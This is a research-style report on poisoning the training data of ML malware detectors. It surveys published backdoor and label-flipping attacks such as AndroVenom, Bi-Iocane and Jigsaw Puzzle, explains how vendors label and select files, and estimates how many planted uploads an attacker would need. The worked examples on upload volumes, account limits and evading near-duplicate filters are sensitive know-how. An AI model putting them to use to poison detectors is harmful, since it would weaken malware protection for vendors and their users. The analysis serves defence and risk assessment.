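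An older Kaspersky page, *The wonders of allowlists (as opposed to denylists)*, put the company's allowlist at about one billion files and said that Kaspersky tested its criteria for trust against data from customers' machines. None of these vendors says whether it trains on allowlisted files. These files would be an obvious choice, since the vendor has already checked them and often knows who made them. PageFold's author would have to apply to each vendor separately and give a plausible identity.

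Files with no detections on a multi-scanner are the most plentiful source and the easiest to add to. Attigah and Igbe collected 44,457 such Mac programs and excluded, among others, those with revoked certificates and those from developers with a record of abuse. From the rest, they accepted as clean only programs that Apple had notarized, that came from a widely trusted publisher, or that were part of macOS. That left 25,835, or 58% of the original set. PageFold could be among them if its author signed it and Apple notarized it.

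Many of the 18,622 rejected programs were surely harmless, because the rules were deliberately strict. But 2,890 of them, about one in six, had the same internal structure as known malware. For example, two versions of a fake perfume shop app differed only in the type of processor they ran on, yet fourteen engines flagged one version and none flagged the other.

### What "clean" can mean

Across these sources, "clean" has at least five meanings. It can mean that a file comes from a known publisher, has a valid digital signature, has no detections, has been in wide use for a long time, or has passed a manual examination. Several of these tests can be wrong about the same program, whether it is harmless or malicious.

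A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer needs a certificate, usually from an authority that has checked the signer's identity, but the authority doesn't vouch for what the program does. A signature is still useful evidence that a file is clean. In Attigah and Igbe's data, 85% of undetected programs had a signature backed by such an authority, compared with 6% of malicious programs.

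Criminals can buy signatures for their malware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that sold them for thousands of dollars from at least May 2025 until Microsoft disrupted the business a year later. The group obtained its certificates from Microsoft's own signing service, very likely by using stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks. Each certificate was valid for 72 hours, and Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 of them. One customer used the service to sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer that gave attackers remote access to the victim's computer. The signatures made malware more likely to get past antivirus programs and other safeguards, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026).

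Revocation would alert a vendor that had labelled these files clean because of their signatures, but it can take a long time. Attigah and Igbe examined 857 revoked certificates linked to Mac malware. Half were revoked within about a day of being issued, but a tenth lasted 576 days or more. Of the malware with a signature backed by an authority, 72% had a certificate that was still unrevoked at the time of the study.

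Attackers can also get malware signed by a trusted developer. DAEMON Tools is a long-established program for opening disc images, files that hold the contents of a CD or DVD. In early May 2026, Kaspersky (2026) discovered that the installers on the program's official website had contained a backdoor since April 8. (This kind of backdoor lets an attacker control a computer, unlike the kind a poisoner plants in a detector.) The installers had the developer's genuine signature. Kaspersky saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries, but the attackers installed more advanced tools on only about a dozen machines. Vanderlee and Carrera say such attacks on finished software remain rare.

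These installers are difficult training examples. If a vendor labels them clean, its detector may learn that the backdoor is harmless. If it labels them malicious, the detector may learn to block legitimate versions of DAEMON Tools, because most of the code is the same. Also training on the legitimate versions, labeled clean, would help the detector identify the part that attackers added.

Even when nobody disputes who made a program, people may disagree about whether it is a threat. In 2016, Enigma Software sued its competitor Malwarebytes for classifying Enigma's SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2 as threats and "potentially unwanted programs". Goldman reports in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that a federal court allowed false advertising claims to proceed in June 2024, after an appeals court had twice revived the case. Goldman, a law professor who thinks the ruling is wrong, expects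 most vendors to stop flagging rival security products, even when the products deserve it. If that happens, some unwanted programs could end up in the clean class because labelling them otherwise is a legal risk.

The table applies each meaning of "clean" to the three cases.

| Meaning of "clean" | Malware signed by Fox Tempest | DAEMON Tools with the backdoor | SpyHunter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known publisher | No, if the vendor checks the signer and not just the program's name | Yes | Yes |
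| Valid signature | Yes, until revocation | Yes | Probably |
| No detections | Possibly, while the file is new | Probably, for about a month | No |
| Long and wide use | No | Yes for the program, no for the altered files | Yes |
| Examined by a person | No, if the analyst examines its behaviour | No, if the analyst examines the altered version | Depends on the analyst's criteria |

Combining several tests would catch most of the signed malware. The DAEMON Tools case is harder because a vendor has to apply the tests to each new file rather than to the program or its publisher. For SpyHunter, the vendor needs a policy on unwanted software. G DATA, a German antivirus company, considers both a program and the conduct of the company behind it. A detector whose only input is the file can't fully learn such a rule.

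Vendors also disagree about more ordinary programs. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) lists reasons vendors have given for blocking programs the testers considered clean, including that a program was too new, had few users among the vendor's customers, or had a licence agreement that lacked required information.

Having a person examine a file is the strictest test, but the result depends on what that person looks for. AppSuite PDF Editor was much like PageFold, but malicious. Hahn and Sorita (2025), who analysed it for G DATA, describe a PDF tool that appeared to work, came with a licence agreement, and spread through websites that ranked high in search results. According to Red Hot Cyber, its makers reported it to antivirus companies as a false positive. G DATA's researchers found a backdoor in it, but an analyst who checked only whether it could edit PDFs might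 have approved it.

Examining a program carefully takes a lot of work. Cure53 (2026), a German security company, reviewed another PDF program, PDFgear, after the Triage sandbox flagged some of its behaviour as suspicious. The 23-page report considers at least eight behaviours separately. Vendors could not do such a thorough review for each of the roughly half a million undetected files that reach VirusTotal each day.

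### Poisoning through other people's programs

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) studied how an attacker could exploit vendors' need for fresh files to plant a backdoor in a malware detector. The backdoor would hide one chosen piece of malware, while the detector would still catch other malware, including close relatives of the hidden file.

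The researchers used EMBER, an older version of the EMBER2024 dataset, with 600,000 labelled training files. Their pattern was three extra sections (named blocks inside a Windows program) that didn't affect what the program did. They added the pattern to some of the harmless training files, retrained the detector, and checked whether it still caught a malicious file with the same pattern. They repeated this with 100 malicious files from each of 234 malware families.

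Hiding a file completely required poisoning an average of 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for a detector built from decision trees. Accuracy on untouched files fell by less than one percentage point. The attack also hid several samples of the WannaCry ransomware from the detectors when 8% of the training data was poisoned.

These shares are more than 100 times the 0.06% per target that Yang and colleagues planted. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Yang and colleagues' files were mislabelled, while Shapira and colleagues' files were correctly labelled "clean".

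One of the two ways Shapira and colleagues propose to get the pattern into vendors' data is to upload altered harmless files to a public service such as VirusTotal. They estimate that complete success would take a few million files. For a training set of 40 million, for example, the attacker would need 7.5%, or three million files, which is more than the number of new files VirusTotal receives in two days. They think a large botnet could manage this if the files were varied enough. However, their estimate doesn't include the files that vendors would discard as duplicates or never select.

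The other way is to contribute code containing the pattern to a widely used public library, ideally as part of a fix for a newly discovered security flaw. Honest developers would then include the code in their own programs, and other people would upload some of those programs to VirusTotal. The attacker wouldn't have to upload anything, buy a signature or apply to an allowlist. Many of these programs could be clean in all five senses, because they would be harmless products from real companies. Some might also reach vendors through app stores or allowlist programmes.

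But the attacker couldn't control which programs used the library. When Shapira and colleagues added the pattern to randomly chosen harmless files, instead of those most similar to the target, the attack still worked but was less effective. They didn't build such a library, or show that a code contribution could reliably add the same three sections to every program that used it. Malware writers also use public libraries, and if the pattern appeared in malicious training files too, the detector would be less likely to associate it with harmless software.

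Nobody appears to have tested either approach outside a laboratory. Shapira and colleagues put the altered files straight into the training data and didn't submit any to a live service.

Attackers have, however, added code to widely used libraries for other purposes. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) uses the case of xz, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, to describe an attacker who first earns the maintainers' trust with harmless contributions. In March 2026, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, North Korean attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript component with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published versions that installed a backdoor on users' computers. The npm repository removed those versions within three hours. Code added only to influence training data would not harm the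 computers that ran it, so it could go unnoticed for much longer.

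## How files are labelled and selected for training

A file in a vendor's corpus needs a label, and the vendor then has to select it for a training set. Most of the public evidence about these steps comes from research, because researchers who publish datasets explain how they did both, while vendors give only outlines.

### Counting detections

The most common way to label a file is to count how many antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 research papers from 2008 to 2018 that used the service. Of the 93 that explained how they turned the engines' verdicts into labels, 82 set a threshold. Fifty counted a file as malicious if one engine flagged it, while two required 40 engines.

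With a low threshold, one engine's mistake is enough to mislabel a file, while a high one leaves many files with too many detections to count as clean and too few to count as malicious. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) labelled a Windows program malicious only if more than 40 engines flagged it, and clean only if none did. VTFeed, a dataset described in *RS-Del* (2023) and drawn from two weeks of VirusTotal's feed in 2020, used almost the same rule and excluded the files in between.

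Labels made this way are probably reliable, but they cover only files on which the engines largely agree. Anderson and Roth call EMBER a relatively "easy" dataset for this reason. A commercial detector also has to classify the difficult files, so a vendor has less freedom to leave them out of training.

For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues required detections from only five engines, none of them known to be connected to another, for example by licensed technology, a company takeover or a data-sharing agreement. This prevents some copied verdicts from counting as independent, but only where the relationship is public. The packed copy of WinRAR that 31 to 40 engines flagged would probably still have counted as malware.

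### Waiting for verdicts to settle

An engine's verdict on a file can change from one day to the next. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows programs that were new to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018, and had the service rescan them daily for over a year. The 65 engines they tracked changed their verdicts 2.6 million times. About two-thirds of these changes came from an engine switching its verdict and then switching back at the next scan. Most changes followed an update to the engine. In 15% of cases, though, the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans, and the researchers could not explain why.

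The threshold determines how many files these changes would relabel. With a threshold of one engine, 42% of the files would have been "malicious" on some days and "clean" on others. With a threshold of two, only 3% would have switched. The figure stayed below 10% for thresholds from two to 31, then climbed to 30% at a threshold of 40. Zhu and colleagues add that a stable label isn't necessarily correct.

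Under the rules for EMBER and EMBER2024, PageFold counts as clean only if it has no detections. About half the files in the study started with none, but 81% of those picked up at least one during the year. Many of these must have been detections by a single engine, since so few files crossed the threshold of two. PageFold's label could therefore depend on the day somebody scans it, even though the program never changes. Its author could improve the odds of a clean label by uploading several variants.

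Waiting gives engines time to detect malware they missed at first. In the few papers reviewed by Zhu and colleagues that included a wait, it ranged from ten days to more than two years. Joyce and colleagues collected verdicts within a day of a file's first upload and again after at least 90 days. They also made sure that every apparently clean file was scanned again at least 30 days after its first upload. They found 6,315 malicious files that no engine had flagged at first, and set them aside as a separate test for detectors. Without the delay, such files could have entered the training set labelled "clean".

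The verdicts may never all settle. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, only 9% of files kept the same verdict from every engine from day 50 to the end. A vendor that waits three months also has to train without the newest malware. Waiting could even help an attacker who wants a rival's accounting program labelled as malware, since it gives more engines time to copy a false detection.

### Trusted engines and human analysts

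Some researchers count detections only from engines they trust. Ten of the reviewed papers used this method, but with different engines and no clear criterion for choosing them. Zhu and colleagues tested nine engines that earlier papers on Windows malware had treated as trusted. When they labelled a file malicious if any of the nine detected it, fewer than 2% of files changed label during the year.

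The researchers also tested accuracy on files they had made themselves, so they knew the right answers. Engines with a good reputation weren't always more accurate. Some of them wrongly flagged many harmless programs whose code the researchers had disguised, as legitimate developers sometimes do to protect their work. Relying on a short list of trusted engines also means an attacker has to manipulate fewer verdicts.

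Analysts can overrule the engines, but Anderson and Roth note that even a well-trained person may take a long time to judge one program. Research datasets therefore use little manual labelling. *BODMAS*, by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, released a dataset made with the security company Blue Hexagon. Its labels combine in-house analysis with several vendors' verdicts, and only about 1% of them came from manual analysis.

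In a 2021 brochure, VirusTotal discourages subscribers from training competing models on antivirus verdicts, a rule that affects all of these methods. The brochure allows other kinds of machine learning, such as training a spam filter on emails with malicious attachments. A vendor that follows the rule has to label VirusTotal's files by other means, such as its own engine, a sandbox or its analysts. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a vendor complies, because they can't tell from a finished detector where its labels came from.

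### Choosing among the labelled files

*SOREL-20M*, the largest of the four main public datasets of Windows programs, comes from two security companies, Sophos and ReversingLabs. Harang and Rudd (2020) say its labels are based on several sources and internal validation, but give no detection threshold. The figures for BODMAS come from the project's page, *BODMAS Malware Dataset*, and cover the whole dataset. EMBER2024 also includes Android apps, Linux programs and PDF files.

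| Dataset | Period | Files for training | How files got their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 2017 | 300,000 malicious, 300,000 clean, 300,000 unlabelled | Malicious with more than 40 detections, clean with none |
| SOREL-20M | January 2017 to April 2019 | 7.6 million malicious, 5.1 million clean | Several sources and internal validation |
| BODMAS | August 2019 to September 2020 | 57,293 malicious, 77,142 clean | In-house analysis and several vendors' verdicts |
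| EMBER2024 | September 2023 to December 2024 | 1.3 million malicious, 1.3 million clean | Malicious with five detections by unrelated engines, clean with none after at least 30 days |

Joyce and colleagues give the fullest account of how they selected files. They sorted each week's files by type and label, then drew a fixed number at random from each group, such as 15,000 malicious and 15,000 clean 32-bit Windows programs.

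Joyce and colleagues also skipped near-duplicates. They gave each file a fingerprint that comes out similar for similar files, and discarded a file if its fingerprint was too close to that of one already chosen from the same week. This rule would probably stop PageFold's author from getting a thousand slightly different variants into one week's selection. But it applied only within a week, so a variant uploaded the following week could still be selected. The training set covers 52 weeks, which would give the author up to 52 chances, each subject to the random draw.

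Weekly quotas limit what an attacker can gain from a sudden flood of uploads. Even a million planted 32-bit Windows programs could fill at most that week's 15,000 places for clean files. The quotas for rarer file types are much smaller. Joyce and colleagues took only 250 clean Linux programs a week, so 25 planted files, if selected, would make up a tenth of that week's clean Linux examples.

Balancing the two classes can also help PageFold's author, because a vendor short of clean files may have to be less selective about them to match the number of malicious files. The vendor could instead use fewer malicious files or repeat some of the clean ones.

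Some researchers also balance the number of files from each malware family. EMBER2024 isn't balanced this way. Its 12 largest families account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 of its 6,787 families have five files or fewer. By contrast, one collection of Android malware contains between 100 and 114 files from each of 196 families. Limiting the number of files per family would restrict an attacker whose planted files all appeared to belong to one family. It wouldn't affect PageFold, because the files it plants are clean and don't belong to any malware family.

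EMBER, SOREL-20M and EMBER2024 all split their files by date, with older files in the training set and newer ones in the test set, so that the test resembles real use, in which a detector scans files made after its training. If a vendor trains only on files from the past year, a planted file will eventually drop out, and the attacker will have to plant new ones.

Commercial training sets are larger and less well documented. Harang and Rudd say they contain tens to hundreds of millions of files. OPSWAT lists the kinds of evidence it uses to label files, and CrowdStrike describes checks for conflicting labels, but neither account includes a detection threshold or a waiting period. Attackers would have to guess these rules, as would anyone outside the companies trying to estimate the risk.

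### AndroVenom

An attacker who can influence antivirus verdicts may be able to influence labels. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studied four commercial antivirus products and found that simple byte patterns could approximate an average of 38% of the recovered signatures. Several patterns had little to do with what the malware did, so harmless content could trigger them. The researchers were concerned that attackers could make antivirus programs delete people's emails and other data. Later studies examined how such false detections could affect training data.

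*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) presents an attack called AndroVenom. The attack alters harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines will flag them, but it adds no harmful behaviour and does not change the features that three well-known research detectors measure. If one of these detectors were trained on such an app, its training data would therefore pair a harmless program's features with the label "malicious".

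The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged them. VirusTotal then deleted the files at their request. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without the alteration, and no engine flagged any of them. A university team could therefore add more than 20,000 modified apps to VirusTotal's collection without any detections.

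Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to avoid polluting public data further. They trained five detectors on about 32,000 apps, half of them malicious, and measured the damage when 1% of the training data consisted of mislabelled harmless apps. At cut-offs that allowed 0.1% false positives, the share of malware caught fell by 1 to 12 percentage points. The largest drop was in a neural network, from 55% to 43%, though its results varied widely between runs. Most of the other detectors lost little. At cut-offs that allowed 1% false positives, no detector lost more than two points.

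The targeted version needed far fewer files. The researchers tried to make the detectors flag the genuine TikTok app by adding five imitations of it labelled "malicious", or 0.015% of the training set. At the looser cut-off, four detectors flagged TikTok in every run and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. At the strict cut-off, two of the five never flagged it, and one of those did not flag it even with 1,000 imitations. A vendor that sets a high cut-off to avoid false positives would therefore have some protection. The experiment had only one target, and the researchers created the imitations as lists of feature values rather than as working apps.

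Another defence compares each training file's label with those of the most similar files. It didn't reliably stop the targeted attack, because the imitations resembled one another and all had the same wrong label. In several tests it also made the detectors worse at catching malware.

### Bi-Iocane

Bi-Iocane, an attack on labels by Yang, Wang and colleagues, can get malware labelled "clean" and harmless programs labelled "malicious". The researchers ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computers to stand in for VirusTotal. They labelled a file "clean" only if all 13 found nothing, and "malicious" if any engine flagged it.

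With 100 planted files per target, or 0.06% of the training set, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average across eight detectors. The planted files for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the set. With only five files per target, the success rate was 56%. When the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, the rate with 100 files rose to 98%, which suggests that using several engines helps a little. Six defences against poisoned training data did not help much either, as the attack still succeeded between 82% and 87% of the time with labels from all 13 engines.

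The researchers also uploaded 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware files to the real VirusTotal. Average detections rose from 0 to 26 for the harmless programs and fell from 52 to 29 for the malware, still far too many to count as clean. The table compares the average detections in both studies with two labelling rules and includes an unflagged PageFold for reference.

| File | Average detections | Malicious at five, clean at none | Malicious above 40, clean at none |
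|---|---|---|---|
| PageFold | 0 | Clean | Clean |
| Altered harmless Android apps (Lan and colleagues) | 13 | Malicious | Left out |
| Altered harmless Windows programs (Bi-Iocane) | 26 | Malicious | Left out |
| Altered Windows malware (Bi-Iocane) | 29 | Malicious | Left out |

Getting a harmless program labelled as malware therefore looks practical wherever a dataset's creator uses a low or moderate threshold. Getting malware labelled clean worked with the 13 engines but not on VirusTotal itself. A threshold of 40 would keep out a typical altered file of any of these three kinds, but it would also discard many difficult files that a detector needs to learn from.

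Both attacks assume that the victim collects the planted files and trains on the labels that antivirus engines gave them. Many academic datasets use such labels. Lan and colleagues don't assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions. A vendor that follows VirusTotal's rule would not train a competing detector on the engines' labels, so the attacks would work against it only if the vendor made the same labelling mistakes itself.

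File selection could also weaken the Bi-Iocane attack. The 100 planted files for each target are lightly modified versions of one file, so a filter like the one used for EMBER2024 would probably remove most of those that arrived in the same week. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of very similar files, recording where each file came from, and examining files whose labels change abruptly or fall close to a threshold. They did not test the attack against duplicate filters, later rescans or manual review.

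### Preference for unfamiliar files

Analysts have time to examine only a small fraction of new files, and another example of a familiar program does little to improve a detector. One solution is to use a drift detector, which is software that ranks new files by how much they differ from the existing training data. Analysts label the most unusual files, which are then added to the next training set.

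Choosing the most unusual files to label can increase an attacker's share of the new training data. Suppose a vendor receives 10,000 files, 100 of them planted, and has time to label 500. If it chooses at random, it will pick about five planted files, or 1% of the new examples. If it chooses the 500 most unusual files and the attacker has made all 100 planted ones unusual enough, the planted files will make up 20%. The analysts wouldn't necessarily keep them out, because files like PageFold are harmless.

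In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested backdoor attacks on this kind of system, using Windows programs, Android apps and two existing drift detectors. In their main tests, the vendor examined the 500 most unusual files from a month of new ones (about 6,200 for Windows). The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and planted altered harmless files, which the analysts correctly labelled "clean".

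With 100 planted files, the backdoor got 87% to 100% of Windows malware carrying the attacker's pattern past the malware detector, depending on how the researchers had designed the pattern. But the malware also has to get past the drift detector, which would otherwise send it to an analyst. The attacker therefore needs planted files that look unusual enough for the vendor to select, and later malware that looks ordinary enough to avoid the drift detector.

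Planting more files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors learn a compressed map of the training data, in which similar files sit close together. The map has limited room near the centre of the clean files. As the number of planted files grew, the detector had to move them outward to tell them apart, and malware with the same pattern moved outward too. That malware then looked unusual and was more likely to reach an analyst.

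To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that every file added during retraining came from the attacker. In practice, planted files would compete with new versions of ordinary software and new malware, which can also look unfamiliar. The study therefore shows what planted files can do once selected, but not how many of the vendor's 500 places an attacker could fill. A vendor could reduce that number by removing near-duplicates before ranking the files, so that a hundred variants of one strange program would take up only one place.

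## What share of the training data an outsider could control

The attacker-controlled share of a training set is the fraction of its files that one outsider planted. Four numbers determine it:

attacker-controlled share = a × k × s / N

The attacker submits *a* files, and the vendor keeps a fraction *k* of them in its corpus. The vendor then selects a fraction *s* of those for a training set of *N* files. Suppose PageFold's author submits 1,000 variants, the vendor keeps half of them, and it selects a tenth of those for a training set of one million files. The author then controls 50 files in the training set, or 0.005%.

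A planted file must also carry the label the attacker wants, so the effective share is the attacker-controlled share multiplied by the fraction of planted training files with that label. If 40 of the 50 variants are labelled "clean", as the attacker wants, the effective share is 0.004%.

### What is known about each number

The attacker chooses how many files to submit (*a*), within the limits that each service sets. VirusTotal's free API allows 500 requests a day per account, or 182,500 a year. Vendors rarely publish limits on how many files they accept from customers' machines.

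There is only indirect evidence about *k*. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) analysed the files that a large security company collected in one day of 2015 from feeds supplied by up to 17 organisations. The company took in about 1.26 million files it had not seen before, and 90% of them were also on VirusTotal. VirusTotal reported more than two million submissions a day at the time, so the company may have been getting roughly half of them. The estimate is loose because the two figures don't count quite the same thing.

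Vendors don't publish *s*, but the public dataset EMBER2024 gives one example. Joyce and colleagues selected 50,500 files a week for it. VirusTotal received about 7.2 million new files a week in late 2021, and at that rate *s* would be about 0.7%. A commercial vendor with a much larger training set would have to select a larger fraction.

Estimates of *N*, the number of training examples, differ by a factor of about a hundred. Kaspersky trains the models in its products on "millions" of examples, while Severi and colleagues write that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions.

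An attacker can estimate what fraction of uploaded files get the needed label by looking up the verdicts on each file. The vendor's own labels are private and can differ from those verdicts.

### A worked example

In their Bi-Iocane experiments, Yang and colleagues planted 0.06% of the training set for each target. To reach the same share of a training set of 20 million files, about the size of the whole SOREL-20M dataset, an attacker would have to plant 12,000 files.

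Suppose also that the vendor draws those 20 million files evenly from a corpus of 235 million, the number that van Liebergen and colleagues saw in a year of VirusTotal's feed. The vendor then selects 8.5% of the corpus. To get 12,000 files selected, the attacker has to get about 141,000 into the corpus, or about 390 a day for a year.

One free VirusTotal account could upload 390 files, which would have been about 0.04% of the 1.03 million new files the service received on an average day in late 2021. VirusTotal now receives more than two million samples a day, including repeats, so the share would probably be even smaller today.

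The size of the training set does not affect this result. When a vendor draws evenly from its corpus, the attacker's share of the training set equals the attacker's share of the corpus, which is 0.06% (141,000 of 235 million files). Training on five million files instead of 20 million would reduce the number of planted files and other files in the same proportion. The formula therefore shortens to a × k / C, where *C* is the size of the corpus. Collecting more files from other people would reduce the attacker's share.

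A corpus of 235 million files is probably too small for this purpose, because van Liebergen and colleagues skipped undetected files for eleven months. At the late-2021 rate, about 375 million new files would have arrived in a full year. In a corpus of that size, the attacker would need 225,000 files, or about 616 a day, which exceeds the daily limit of a single free account.

An attacker would have to submit even more files if some were lost at other steps. With the smaller corpus, losing half the files before they reached the vendor would raise the number to 282,000. If half of the remaining files got the wrong label, the number would double to 564,000, or about 1,550 a day. Submitting that many would take at least four free accounts, which VirusTotal's rules forbid.

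### When a thousand variants count as one

The calculation so far counts every planted file as a separate candidate for training, but many vendors probably remove near-duplicates first. VirusTotal computes a structural fingerprint for most file types, and files built the same way often share one. In van Liebergen and colleagues' data, 220 million files had 17.4 million different fingerprints, an average of about 13 files per fingerprint.

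A vendor that kept one file per fingerprint would keep only one of 141,000 PageFold variants with the same structure. That file would be 0.000005% of the 20 million.

The same filter would also remove most of everyone else's files, shrinking the corpus from 235 million files to about 33 million. These would be one file for each of the 17.4 million fingerprints, plus the 15.6 million files that have no fingerprint. To fill a training set of 20 million, the vendor would have to use about 60% of them. An attacker whose files all had different structures would then need only about 20,000 files in the corpus, or 54 a day, to get 12,000 selected. Removing near-duplicates is therefore a strong defence against an attacker who makes trivial variants, but it increases the influence of one who can make structurally different files.

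The result also depends on how the vendor measures similarity. Almost every file in the same data had a TLSH value, the fingerprint that Joyce and colleagues compared to find near-duplicates for EMBER2024. The files had 204 million different values, so a vendor that removed only exact TLSH matches would discard just 13% of the files.

### Shares of a class, a file type or a family

Planted files can make up a larger share of the part of the training set that matters to the attacker than of the whole set. If half of the 20 million files are clean, 12,000 planted clean files make up 0.06% of the whole set and 0.12% of the clean class.

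A given share of the training data amounts to fewer files when a vendor trains a separate detector for each file type. In EMBER2024's training set, 0.06% is about 940 of the 32-bit Windows programs but 16 of the Linux programs.

Malware families can be smaller still. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 74,360 family names in their year of data, and 56% of them applied to only one file, though some of the names probably identify detection rules rather than real families. If a vendor trained a model to recognise families, one planted file with a matching label could make up half of the training examples for a family that otherwise had only one.

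An attacker can also concentrate planted files around one target. For example, Yang and colleagues planted 100 near-copies for each target, which could make up most of the training examples most similar to it but only a tiny share of the full training set.

The choice of *N* also matters when a vendor updates an existing detector instead of training a new one. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on detectors that vendors fine-tune, or continue training on newly collected files. If each update used one month of new files, about 31 million at the late-2021 rate, an attacker would need about 18,500 files for a share of 0.06%. The attacker would have to supply as many files per day as for a year's corpus of 375 million, but for only a month. The model would retain much of what it had learned from older files, so 0.06% of an update might have less effect than 0.06% of a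 full training set.

### What laboratory attacks needed

The best-known study of backdoors in malware detectors used larger shares than 0.06%. Severi and colleagues trained detectors on the 600,000 labelled files of EMBER and planted correctly labelled clean files that carried a pattern. Their strongest attack against a detector built from decision trees used 6,000 planted files, or 1%. The detector then caught less than 3% of malware with the pattern, although it had caught all of those files before the poisoning. With 1,500 planted files, or 0.25%, it still missed more than half.

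That attacker knew the detector and could set any of its input features, though doing so would often break a real program. Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could study the detector only by querying it and could change only 17 features, which they had managed to alter in working Windows programs. With 1% of the training data planted, the detector caught about 45% of malware with the pattern. Their most limited attacker had no access to the detector, had only a fifth of the training data, and used a less conspicuous pattern. Detection fell by about 11% with 1% of the data planted and by about 40% with 4% (24,000 files).

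A narrower aim can require fewer files. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. They designed a backdoor that works mainly for one family, because it depends on both the planted pattern and traits that the family's files already share. They tested it on 149,534 Android apps, using two-thirds for training. Planted apps made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100.

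The backdoor hid between 74% and 98% of the malware in ten target families. When the researchers repeated the test on three of the families with patterns they could build from pieces of real app code, it hid 79% to 93%. The families had between 34 and 1,021 files each in the whole collection, and four of them had fewer files than there were planted apps. The researchers also left the target families out of the training data in the main tests. When they included about two-thirds of a family's files, correctly labelled as malware, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time for the three families they tried.

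The same share of poisoned files can have very different effects, depending on which files the attacker chooses. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) added a pattern of rare values to clean files that made up 1% of a training set of 208,000 files from EMBER2024. The backdoor hid 16% of the malware carrying the pattern when the clean files were chosen at random, and 99% when they resembled malware. A likely reason is that an ordinary clean file contains plenty of other evidence that it is clean, so the detector can classify it correctly without learning the pattern.

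A pattern that is easy for a detector to learn can also be easy for a vendor to spot. Both of these tests used a pattern of rare values, and in the random case a standard filter for unusual data found every planted file. Utomo and colleagues also tried values that often occur together in clean files. On the older EMBER data, the filter found only about 1% of the planted files that resembled malware and carried this second pattern, which still hid 79% of malware. The filter could therefore reduce an attacker's *s* to almost zero with one pattern and barely change it with another. The researchers changed lists of feature values rather than working programs, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

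### The effect of labels

Planted files with the wrong label count as wasted in the effective share. An experiment in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) suggests that these files can work against the attacker.

In one study, researchers used automatic tools to alter real malware so that a detector would classify it as harmless, then added some of the altered files to a training set. They varied the share of the training data that the altered files made up, from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of those files mislabelled "clean", from none to all. They trained 99 detectors on each of two datasets, one organised by malware family and the other by type, such as Trojan or spyware.

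On the first dataset, a detector trained without the altered files missed 26% of altered malware. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of its training data, it missed 93%, though its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. When no more than a tenth of the added files were mislabelled, the detector generally caught more altered malware than it had without them, because it learned from the correctly labelled files what such malware looks like. When a fifth or more were mislabelled, it caught less than it had without them at every share tested.

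If an attacker planted 1,000 altered malware files and got 100 of them labelled "clean", the attacker's effective share would be calculated from those 100 files. In this experiment, the other 900 would have more than cancelled the effect of the 100. The formula therefore overstates the threat when few of the planted files get the label the attacker needs.

The turning point of a tenth to a fifth may not hold for other datasets. The first dataset covered only 17 malware families, and a detector trained on it caught 28% of the malware in the second dataset. On the second, more varied dataset, detectors missed 73% of altered malware before any poisoning, and they generally improved even when a fifth of the added files were mislabelled.

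This effect is less of a risk for PageFold's author, because a harmless program should be labelled "clean". But if some variants were mislabelled "malicious", the detector might learn to associate their pattern with malware.

### Percentages and absolute numbers

The table gives the share and the number of files for each of these experiments, and for the Bi-Iocane attack and the targeted version of AndroVenom. The last column shows how many files the same share would be in a training set of 20 million.

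| Experiment | Training files | Share planted | Files planted | Result | Same share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, strongest attacker | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 | Over 97% of malware with the pattern missed | 200,000 |
| The same, fewer files | 600,000 | 0.25% | 1,500 | More than half missed | 50,000 |
| The same, most limited attacker | 600,000 | 4% | 24,000 | Detection down by about 40% | 800,000 |
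| Yang and colleagues, Jigsaw Puzzle | About 100,000 | 0.1% | About 100 | 74% to 98% of the target family missed | 20,000 |
| Utomo and colleagues, rare values | 208,000 | 1% | About 2,080 | 16% or 99% missed, depending on the files chosen | 200,000 |
| Košťál and Jureček, first dataset | Not stated | 0.5% | Not stated | Altered malware missed rose from 26% to 93% | 100,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, Bi-Iocane | About 169,000 | 0.06% per target | 100 per target | 92% of targets misjudged | 12,000 |
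| Lan and colleagues, AndroVenom | About 32,000 | 0.015% | 5 | TikTok flagged by most detectors | 3,000 |

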